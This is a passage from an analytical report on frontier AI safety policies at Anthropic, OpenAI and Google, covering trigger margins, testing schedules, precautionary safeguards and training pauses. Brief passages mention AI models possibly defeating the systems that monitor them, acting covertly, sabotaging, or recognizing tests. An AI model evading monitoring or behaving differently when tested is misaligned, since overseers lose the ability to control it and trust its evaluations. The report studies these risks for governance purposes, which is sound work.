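| At every fourfold gain | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Every three months | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Every six months | 4.3 | 18.7 |

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, testing every six months is safer than waiting for a fourfold gain, because compute grows only threefold between tests. At 81-fold annual growth, six-month testing is much less safe, because compute grows ninefold in that time. A company can protect itself at both rates by testing after a fourfold gain or six months, whichever comes first, as in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

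Anthropic's original policy had a sixfold buffer, which is just enough at the ninefold rate. With tests at every fourfold gain, the buffer leaves room for 1.5-fold growth during confirmation and the installation of safeguards. Effective compute grows by that much in about 67 days at the ninefold rate and 34 days at the 81-fold rate. At the faster rate, a month of testing would use up nearly all of that time, and the safeguards would arrive almost a month late.

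A twofold allowance for weak elicitation (*u* = 2) makes the sixfold buffer too small. The required margins double to about 11.5-fold and 16.6-fold. Dividing the sixfold buffer by 2 leaves threefold, which is less than the fourfold gap between quick tests. The allowance is modest, since most of the techniques in the 2023 survey of improvements after training had gains above fivefold on particular tasks, although developers now build many of them into their models before testing.

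The gap between quick tests accounts for most of the margin in this example, about four-fifths on a logarithmic scale at ninefold growth. Testing at every twofold gain would cut the margin from 5.8-fold to 2.9-fold, a larger reduction than making confirmation and safeguards instantaneous. More frequent quick tests are therefore probably the easiest way to make a trigger safer, but they produce more false alarms because each test is another chance for a score to exceed the alert threshold by luck.

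### Longer tests and older models

More time for an assessment lets evaluators find more of what a model can do, but the model they are testing gets older. In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it reports that the delay let its teams refine their elicitation and produced better evaluations. Anthropic later moved to a six-month interval. If the calendar alone determines when tests take place, the three extra months multiply the needed margin by 1.7 at ninefold annual growth and by 3 at 81-fold annual growth.

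The same trade-off applies within a single assessment. A cautious developer should adjust the results upward for abilities the evaluators may have missed, and again for growth since the checkpoint was saved. An extra month of testing reduces the first adjustment but multiplies the second by 1.2 at ninefold annual growth, or by 1.44 at 81-fold annual growth.

Suppose that the extra month would reduce the likely shortfall in elicitation from twofold to 1.5-fold, an improvement by a factor of 1.33. At ninefold growth the month is worthwhile, because it removes more uncertainty than it adds. At 81-fold growth it adds more than it removes, so the developer would learn more about its current models by finishing sooner and testing a newer checkpoint. The best length for an assessment therefore gets shorter as progress speeds up, unless the evaluators can also work faster.

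This comparison is limited because experiments with human volunteers have a minimum length, and stopping one halfway may provide almost no evidence. A developer that needs such an experiment cannot shorten it by a month to test a newer model, so its trigger must leave a wider margin.

Evaluators can also look ahead, as METR did when it tested GPT-5. METR received the model four weeks before release and considered whether modest further development could make it dangerous in the areas METR was studying. METR said that developers should ideally do this, before or during training, because they know their training plans. A developer can at least base its estimate of *G* on the computation and methods it intends to use, whereas an outside evaluator has to guess.

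### How companies set their margins

Anthropic set a sixfold buffer but could not measure it. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It lacked techniques to predict with confidence how close a model was to a threshold, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

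The 2025 policy required evaluators to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", but set no numerical buffer. Anthropic defined "widely accessible" as available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. This wording addresses fine-tuning and scaffolding, which a buffer stated only in training computation can leave out. But outsiders cannot easily check whether the remaining margin is large enough, because that depends on which advances count as surprising.

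If a model was just below a threshold, the policy also allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold gain until the stronger safeguards were in place. This reduces *f* in the formula, so a twofold limit halves the margin the developer needs.

For automated AI research, Anthropic set its alert threshold at the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The capability threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic aimed to have the stronger security standard in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the alert threshold. Preparing the safeguards this early makes *s* small, which partly makes up for the difficulty of expressing the distance between the two abilities as a multiple of effective compute.

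Google DeepMind also started with a sixfold buffer. In the 2024 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold gain in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It would design the tests so that a model triggered them while still at least sixfold in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, below a Critical Capability Level. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold gain corresponds to making a model 2 to 2.5 times larger.

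A buffer of exactly sixfold covers only the gap between tests. A model just below the alert threshold at one test could be at the Critical Capability Level by the next, with no time left for confirmation or safeguards. Allowing two months for these steps would require a margin of about 8.7-fold at ninefold growth and 12.5-fold at 81-fold growth. If its safeguards were not ready when a model reached the alert threshold, Google would gain time by putting further development or deployment on hold, or by taking other measures such as more precise tests. The sixfold buffer was therefore adequate only if the company was willing to take those measures.

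The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer gives a number. The alert threshold now has to show when a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. It can be based on expert judgment as well as test results, and evaluators try to use suitable scaffolding and enough computation to show what people are likely to build with the model.

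Google can also move the alert threshold in either direction. If progress becomes too fast for the buffer, it may adjust the threshold or test more often. If a model reaches the threshold but turns out to be far from the Critical Capability Level, and the risks remain acceptable, Google may update the threshold to keep the buffer appropriate.

Both changes make sense under the formula. A higher *G* calls for a wider margin, and better evidence about a model's distance from the danger may justify a narrower one. But raising an alert threshold just after a model has passed it is also an easy way to dismiss an inconvenient alert. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that developers define and agree on capability thresholds when they design a test, not debate them during the evaluation. The same precaution would help with alert thresholds. A company could state in advance what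 evidence would justify raising one, and apply the new threshold only to later models.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is more explicit about what a margin should include. It is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code must allow for capability improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, and safeguards that fail or that someone gets around. The formula above includes only the first two, so a company following the code would need a further allowance for imperfect safeguards. Each company sets its own margin and must justify it in a report to the EU's AI Office, which must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

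By late 2025, many companies had not dealt adequately with post-training gains. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company accounts for fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar improvements when it assesses capability. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on this criterion. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Anthropic received credit for considering widely accessible enhancements, and Microsoft for repeating its tests at least every six months to track such progress.

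Scores for testing frequency were also uneven. Anthropic scored 100% for a policy, since replaced, that combined a time limit with a growth factor. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or when performance increases sixfold, but seven companies again scored 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. Even so, if a policy includes neither a testing schedule nor an allowance for later improvements, outsiders cannot calculate whether its trigger leaves enough margin.

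### Where the formula can fail

The formula assumes steady growth, but a sudden jump can use up the whole margin between two tests. A recent example is models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, researchers made a median forecast that models could exceed a time horizon of 7 minutes on such tasks by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly everything in the test set. The full range is 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028. A developer that had used the earlier trend to choose *G* for this skill would have left far too little margin.

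A wider margin is an inefficient defense against jumps, since nobody knows how large the next one will be. It is often better to test when a jump is most likely, such as after a new stage of reinforcement learning. Google now checks for material changes in capability when it completes a post-training run. The Frontier Model Forum reports that research and assessment teams often work together to identify training runs that may produce large gains, for example because of a new model design or a better algorithm. Developers that increase capability in small, planned steps tend to have fewer surprises.

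Harder tests also help, because if the most difficult test is only slightly beyond current models, a model that jumps far ahead will pass everything, and evaluators won't know how far it has gone. Bova and colleagues found in simulations that developers should divide their effort between tests near the current level and tests of much more severe dangers. The tests of severe dangers limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

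Effective compute also may not track the dangerous skill. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pre-training on a weighted mix of relevant data, such as code and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that improvements in models, tools and computing resources need not advance every ability equally, and that whether existing tests remain adequate depends partly on how much margin there was to begin with.

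The error can be large. Suppose hacking ability improves twice as fast, on the logarithmic scale, as the overall measure. When effective compute has grown fourfold, hacking ability has improved as much as it normally would with 16-fold growth. The 5.8-fold margin must then be squared, to about 33-fold.

A developer can avoid this conversion by setting the alert threshold on a test of the dangerous skill itself. It then needs a growth rate for that skill, but usually has fewer results to estimate it from. It also has to know how test scores relate to real attacks, and the Frontier Model Forum says that developers cannot yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world ability. Tests of the dangerous skill still seem the better basis for an alert threshold, because even an uncertain estimate of that skill is more useful than a precise estimate of a different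 ability. The developer can then use effective compute to help decide when to run the tests.

Correcting for all these uncertainties widens the margin, so models activate the trigger long before they reach the capability threshold. In the worked example, at ninefold growth, a model at the alert threshold is about 9.6 months from the capability threshold, or more than 13 months with the twofold allowance for weak elicitation. During that time, every new leading model from the company will activate the trigger. It then no longer helps the company choose which models to examine, and evaluators have to assess all of them in full or set priorities some other way.

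A permanent alarm is a problem if it also activates strong safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that protections against misuse and theft can restrict beneficial uses and slow development, so a company should apply the stronger ones where the risk justifies these drawbacks. Staff may also start to treat a permanent alarm as routine. More frequent quick tests are again the best remedy. In the example without an elicitation allowance, testing at every twofold gain shortens the period between the alert threshold and the capability threshold from 9.6 months to 5.8 months.

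Better scheduling will not help if the confirmatory assessment cannot settle the question. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that there might be a substantial period when it could not show that models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either. By February 2026, this was becoming a problem for the threshold on automated AI research. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling it out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. Anthropic had already decided not to rely on those assessments alone. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

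## Safeguards applied before the answer is known

A developer that makes a precautionary designation protects a model as though it had crossed a capability threshold, before knowing whether it has. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2025 and have applied the stronger safeguards to later models.

### From an inconclusive test to stronger safeguards

Anthropic set out the procedure in its 2025 policy, which grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for every model, and ASL-3 was the next level up. Each level combined a deployment standard, which limits what users can do with a model, and a security standard, which protects the weights from theft. The procedure had four steps:

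1. Evaluators try to show that the model is far enough below the capability threshold.
2. If they cannot show this, the company acts as though the model has crossed the threshold.
3. Engineers install the ASL-3 safeguards, and the company's leaders judge from a written report whether the safeguards are good enough.
4. Meanwhile, evaluators check that the model is well below the next set of thresholds, for which ASL-3 would not be enough.

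Under this rule, an inconclusive assessment leads to stronger safeguards, whereas a company that waited for proof of danger would leave its safeguards unchanged. But the rule doesn't help when evaluators are confidently wrong. If weak elicitation makes a model look harmless, they will believe they have shown that it is below the threshold, and the company will keep the weaker safeguards.

ASL-3 depends on a check that the model has not reached the next thresholds. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerned models that could help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one concerned models that could help state weapons programs that have moderate resources and expert teams. The ASL-3 security standard covered theft of the model's weights by criminals, terrorists and many other attackers,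 but not by states that specifically target Anthropic. The company left those states out because the follow-up assessment should confirm that the model would not meaningfully help them. If evaluators cannot confirm this, ASL-3 protects the weights against too few attackers.

OpenAI leaves the decision to judgment. Its Safety Advisory Group weighs all the available evidence. The framework's list of options for the group does not include treating a model as over the threshold while the question is open. The group can still recommend this, and OpenAI has done it several times, but a fixed rule would be harder to set aside when a release date is close.

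### Measures for the weeks before the full safeguards

Safeguards take time to build, so Anthropic's 2025 policy also allowed interim measures. These had to give the same level of assurance as ASL-3 while being faster or simpler to introduce. They would probably make the product less useful to customers. For example, a company that doesn't yet have a precise filter for dangerous biology questions can block a much wider range of biology questions. Where several measures were safe enough, Anthropic promised to choose the one that changed least for customers.

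| Measure | Risk it reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking some of the model's answers | Misuse by customers, whatever tools they have built | Theft of the weights |
| Using a weaker model for one subject | Misuse by customers in that subject | Theft of the weights |
| Making automated monitoring more sensitive | Misuse that would otherwise go unnoticed | Harm done before anyone responds |
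| Keeping the weights on an isolated network | Theft of the weights | Misuse by customers |
| Withdrawing the model | Misuse by customers | Theft of the weights |
| Deleting the weights | Future theft | Copies that thieves already have |

Anthropic would withdraw a model or delete its weights only if milder measures could not reduce the risk enough. It would replace a withdrawn model with one below the threshold, and could restore the original once the company met the ASL-3 deployment standard. It would delete the weights if it could not keep them safe. Anthropic expected to need either measure only rarely. It also planned to pause training equally capable models until ASL-3 security was in place.

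These interim measures applied only once Anthropic had determined that a model needed ASL-3, so they did not cover the period between the preliminary trigger and that decision. In the invented case of Heron, the trigger fired on March 9, the company reached its decision on April 13, and full safeguards were in place on May 11. Interim measures would have covered the four weeks after the decision but not the five weeks before it.

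Anthropic could not release a new model until it had finished the assessment, so the gap matters for an unreleased model mainly because someone could steal the weights. The gap matters more for a model already on sale. Anthropic's policy called for new tests of existing models once six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated, and customers would have kept their usual access during those tests.

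### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. It announced the decision on May 22, 2025, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025).

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2 but had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to give its next frontier model stronger protections even if testing had not yet shown that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready early, and it expected the first version of them to need corrections.

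Tests of Opus 4 then gave the company more reason for concern. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and it was better at using tools. Some outside experts who tried to misuse it reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, another model from the same generation, improved less and did not approach the threshold.

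These results show a real difference between the models, but not that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic said only that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, though it did rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4. It added that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, so the interval between trigger and confirmation tends to lengthen as the risk rises.

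The main new safeguard on users' conversations was the real-time screening that Anthropic had described in 2024. Separate language models called classifiers blocked a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report weaknesses and planned to fix them within days or weeks.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One required two people to authorize access to them. Another limited how quickly data could leave the company's systems, because stealing the weights would require moving a great deal of data. Anthropic expected to find flaws in this first version of the controls and to keep improving it.

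### OpenAI's High designations

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

This changed how OpenAI justified its releases. In April, it had written that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release. With ChatGPT agent, it could no longer rely on those limitations in biology, so the case for release depended on how well the safeguards worked. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT agent refused requests that might be meant to help someone make a biological weapon, and other systems flagged potentially unsafe requests for expert review.

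OpenAI repeated the decision for GPT-5 in August 2025, again saying that it lacked definitive evidence and was taking a precautionary approach. In February 2026, it first designated a model High in cybersecurity, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Later that year, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

A High designation in cybersecurity also restricts how OpenAI uses the model internally. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that is High in biology needs protection against theft during development and against misuse before outside release. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs both, and before OpenAI's own staff use it on a large scale, it also needs safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI is concerned that a model skilled at hacking might defeat the systems that restrict and monitor it. These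 internal safeguards are valuable during a confirmatory assessment because a company may already be using the unreleased model for its own work. OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt at the higher, Critical level with Astra.

### Sabotage reports

Anthropic handled its threshold for automated AI research differently. Under the 2025 policy, a model that crossed it would need ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case". The affirmative case was a written argument that identified the most pressing risks from a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already introduced ASL-3 security in May 2025, so the written argument was the main extra requirement.

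In its sabotage risk reports, Anthropic began to do much of this work without conceding that a model had crossed the threshold. It published its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, even though it had found the model to be below the threshold. The company's decision to examine the danger therefore no longer depended on a difficult and partly subjective finding.

A sabotage report covers what a model is likely to do as well as what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long analysis of this kind. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely, and that its controls are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from several other forms of misalignment. If one part of the argument proves wrong, the others may still hold.

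This is a reasonable substitute when nobody can measure the threshold precisely, but it doesn't remove the problem of capability growth. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than it expects. A new checkpoint could therefore make a sabotage report less reliable as easily as it could make a capability test out of date.

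### The rules since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and removed the list of interim measures and the rule about acting as though a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, is still the latest, according to the policy page Anthropic updated on December 2, 2026.

In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. For models that could help experts develop new types, it will apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It describes its other safeguards in its Risk Reports and must either keep to those descriptions or report the changes. This version no longer prescribes withdrawing a model or deleting its weights as responses. Anthropic's commitments to delay development depend mainly on what its competitors are doing, though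 it says it may also pause in other circumstances.

For known biological weapons, the new approach covers the period between the trigger and the decision, because the safeguards are already in place when testing begins. It offers less protection when a new danger requires safeguards that do not exist yet. The old policy at least committed Anthropic to equivalent temporary protection or withdrawal while engineers built the safeguards.

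Anthropic's new threshold for automated research shows how long a crossing can remain in doubt. The company considers the threshold met if, for example, it sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. On November 5, METR (2026) agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 15 models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

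A few days later, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, that the model had not met the threshold, but that this finding was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold because of the progress it expected, not because of what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

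If METR's suspicion is correct, the crossing came almost four months before Anthropic announced it. METR still considered the risk from the July models low, which suggests that the exact date of a crossing can matter less than the safeguards in place at the time. But some duties depend on the date, such as Anthropic's obligation to obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. METR had published its review before Anthropic's announcement, so the late finding did less harm than it might have.

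### Benefits and costs of acting early

OpenAI's researchers defended early safeguards by comparing the two possible mistakes. In a social media post quoted by Fortune, Boaz Barak wrote that OpenAI could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". An unnecessary filter wastes some users' time, while the lack of a needed one could contribute to many deaths. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the designation as a model for other developers, but cautioned that the framework's ability to prevent misuse would depend on how open questions about it were resolved.

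Early safeguards also reduce the margin that a trigger must leave. In the earlier worked example, the required margin was 5.8-fold at ninefold yearly growth and 8.3-fold at 81-fold yearly growth. If the safeguards take effect as soon as the trigger fires, growth during the two months of confirmation and installation no longer matters for that threshold. The margin then falls to fourfold, the gap between quick tests, at either growth rate. Anthropic's original sixfold buffer would have been large enough in both cases, with a 1.5-fold allowance for weak elicitation.

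These safeguards first hinder people doing legitimate work. Vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as weapon makers, and Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will inevitably block some harmless requests. To limit this, it blocks only a narrow range of requests and exempts vetted organizations from some of the filters. To qualify, an organization needs an established relationship with Anthropic, basic security and a record of following the company's rules. Large laboratories can probably meet these conditions more easily than new ones or independent researchers, who are therefore likely to have more of their harmless requests blocked.

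A temporary precaution can also become permanent. In May 2025, Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. By 2026, it had promised to maintain them, and OpenAI had extended its High designations to more models. Neither company has much reason to finish investigating an old model when the best possible result is permission to relax its safeguards, especially if a stronger successor would need them anyway. Keeping the protections is therefore sensible for the newest models, but the case is less clear for older, weaker ones. Without a finished assessment, users of those older models have no evidence with which to challenge the protections.

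OpenAI may also weaken its safeguard requirements, regardless of its own test results, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Critics of Anthropic have focused on what the company promised to do before the next threshold. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company changed an earlier commitment before it released Opus 4. Anthropic's changelog records a relevant change in March 2025, when the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic said that thresholds do not fall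 neatly into levels, and promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

A commenter on the post asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its promise if it was only treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. A company that makes a precautionary designation can install the safeguards while leaving it unclear whether its other promises tied to the threshold now apply. Companies could avoid this by stating that a precautionary designation activates the same duties as a confirmed crossing. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close, since it required both the stronger safeguards and the check on the next threshold.

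A company can also change the safeguards shortly before it needs them. On May 14, 2025, eight days before the Opus 4 announcement, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect that danger. This argument is plausible for the biological danger, but the timing makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet.

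Acting without a clear finding also makes it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince governments and competitors to act. In February 2026, it conceded that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for industry-wide action. A precautionary designation can therefore protect one company's users while rivals release similar models with fewer safeguards.

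Applying safeguards early is most convincing when the next level of safeguards already exists and is affordable. Anthropic found that it could introduce ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but warned that the protections for higher levels might be impossible without help from others. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models, and the company said it would halt further development until it had specified them. At that level, treating a model as over the threshold could mean stopping work on it. Even companies with working safeguards may need more time. In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of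 advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

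## Pausing training while an assessment is pending

When a preliminary trigger fires, a developer can pause some of its work until the confirmatory assessment is finished. The checkpoint being tested may then still be the developer's newest model when the result arrives. But there are several kinds of pause, and each allows some capability growth to continue.

### What a company can pause

| What the company pauses | Growth this stops | Growth this leaves running |
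|---|---|---|
| The current training run | Further training of the model under assessment | Scaffolding around saved checkpoints, research on better methods, the company's other runs |
| Reinforcement learning only | Sudden gains in skills that a program can check, such as hacking | Pre-training, scaffolding, research |
| The next larger run | A stronger successor | Post-training of existing models, scaffolding, research |
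| Internal use | The new model's help with research, and tools that staff build around it | Training, and research with older models |
| Release | Scaffolding and fine-tuning by customers | All growth inside the company |

None of these pauses affects a rival company.

A developer that halts the current run can restart it from the last checkpoint, so it loses time but no finished work. It also has to decide what to do with the idle machines. If it moves them to another run, that run's model becomes more capable instead, and if researchers use them for experiments, the next model benefits.

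Research on better methods usually continues too. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, a company that halted all training for two months could still improve its algorithms about 1.2-fold. Its models would not benefit until training resumed, when the improvement could arrive all at once. The assessment stays current during the halt, but the halt only delays some of the growth.

Pausing only reinforcement learning may prevent more capability growth per day of delay than pausing pre-training, because a few more weeks can multiply the computation spent on reinforcement learning but add little to a long pre-training run.

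If a company delays its next larger run, it can still do more post-training on the model under assessment. The delayed run may also turn out better than if it had started on time. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run that starts six weeks late can use methods about 1.23 times as efficient.

The best choice depends on where the harm would come from. If the danger is misuse by customers, holding back the release is enough, and halting training adds little. If the danger is theft, a training halt limits how capable a stolen model could be, but thieves can still take the existing checkpoint. If the danger is that AI will speed up AI research, the company needs to keep the new model away from its own researchers, whether or not it sells the model.

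### What the written rules require

Anthropic's 2025 policy and the OpenAI and Google frameworks base restrictions on an assessment's finding. None of them requires a halt to training just because an assessment is under way.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would pause training once it had determined that a model needed the ASL-3 security standard and could not introduce that standard immediately. The pause covered any model with at least as much effective compute as that model. Training could resume when ASL-3 security was in place and Anthropic had established that it was sufficient for the model being trained. Resuming did not require the deployment standard, so the pause mainly protected against theft. Anthropic planned to warn staff that such pauses might happen and to rehearse them.

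Anthropic would enforce this rule by monitoring models during pre-training and comparing them with the model that needed protection. But a check made only during pre-training can miss a large gain from later reinforcement learning, like the one between GPT-4o and o1.

At OpenAI, a finding of High capability does not stop training, but a finding of Critical capability stops it until the company has specified the safeguards and security controls a Critical model needs. Development can then continue if the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The length of the halt therefore depends partly on how long OpenAI takes to write those requirements. In April 2025, the company expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. If it publishes adequate standards first, reaching Critical will no longer automatically halt training, although the safeguards must still be in place.

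OpenAI also requires extra safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical, so some protection can begin before the assessment ends. But its Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which makes a broad pause based on preliminary evidence less likely.

One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical for AI self-improvement could trigger a halt very late. A model meets this definition if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks). The company must be able to sustain that pace for several months, and after three months it could already have made about three such improvements. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent, which might give an earlier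 warning.

If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level for misuse, Google must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model outside the company, but not before using it internally or training it further. For levels that concern AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development. However, Google accepts further development of these models only if it has reached the recommended security level or judges its existing security adequate, for example because other models with similar capabilities are no better protected.

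This is narrower than Google's 2024 framework, under which Google might have paused development if its safeguards were not ready at the alert threshold. The distinction is reasonable for customer misuse, since customers cannot use a model that is still in training. It is harder to defend if the model could cause harm inside the company, or if training continues for months while engineers prepare safeguards for a weaker checkpoint.

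METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most advanced. A company following it would halt frontier development if it could not confirm, within four weeks of starting a full evaluation, that its security matched the model's capabilities. Before enlarging a leading model, the company would also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the planned training would not take the model past a threshold for which it lacked safeguards. A third party would have to approve the safety case, and training could not go further than the case allowed.

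The hypothetical model Heron shows how much these rules differ. Suppose the trigger fires on March 9 and Heron's full evaluation begins that day, the decision on April 13 calls for stronger security, and that security is in force on May 11.

| Rule | Would training of Heron stop? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes, from April 13 to May 11 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Only if Heron is Critical and OpenAI has not specified the safeguards, or they are not in place |
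| Google, 2026 | Only if Google judges its existing security inadequate |
| METR template | Yes, from April 6 to May 11, or earlier if training reaches the limit in the safety case |

Training could continue for at least the first four weeks under all four rules, unless it reached the limit in METR's safety case. That limit is probably the best compromise for the period before a finding. The company can keep training up to an amount it has already justified, and a false alarm disrupts its work little. But the limit depends on a forecast of how capability will grow with further training, and sudden gains from reinforcement learning make such forecasts unreliable.

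### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains the pause rule. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all acted together but one party acting alone may achieve little or make things worse. Its argument has four steps:

1. The risk to society depends on all the leading developers, not on one company's models.
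2. If a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The careful developer falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.
4. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe.

Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Google considers its recommended security levels effective only if the whole industry applies them.

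Williams and Freund give a second reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could lead to expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This is a serious problem for a confirmatory assessment, because the people who decide whether the evidence is sufficient also stand to lose from a positive finding.

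The old promise was also weaker than many people believed because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote contained an escape clause. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version's broader clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In principle, then, every commitment was already conditional. Before version 3.0, Anthropic started with strong requirements that it could relax if rivals did less. It now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

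Some critics felt misled by this history. They complained that Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was, and Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression. They also raise several objections of their own:

- Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have damaged its reputation.
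- A real pause would have been a credible warning to governments and the public. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect.
- Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without becoming more open in return.
- If the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

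Williams and Freund nevertheless came to support the change on balance. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. Pausing would have meant falling behind. Using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic drop the promise and explain why, partly because they had always doubted that it would pause.

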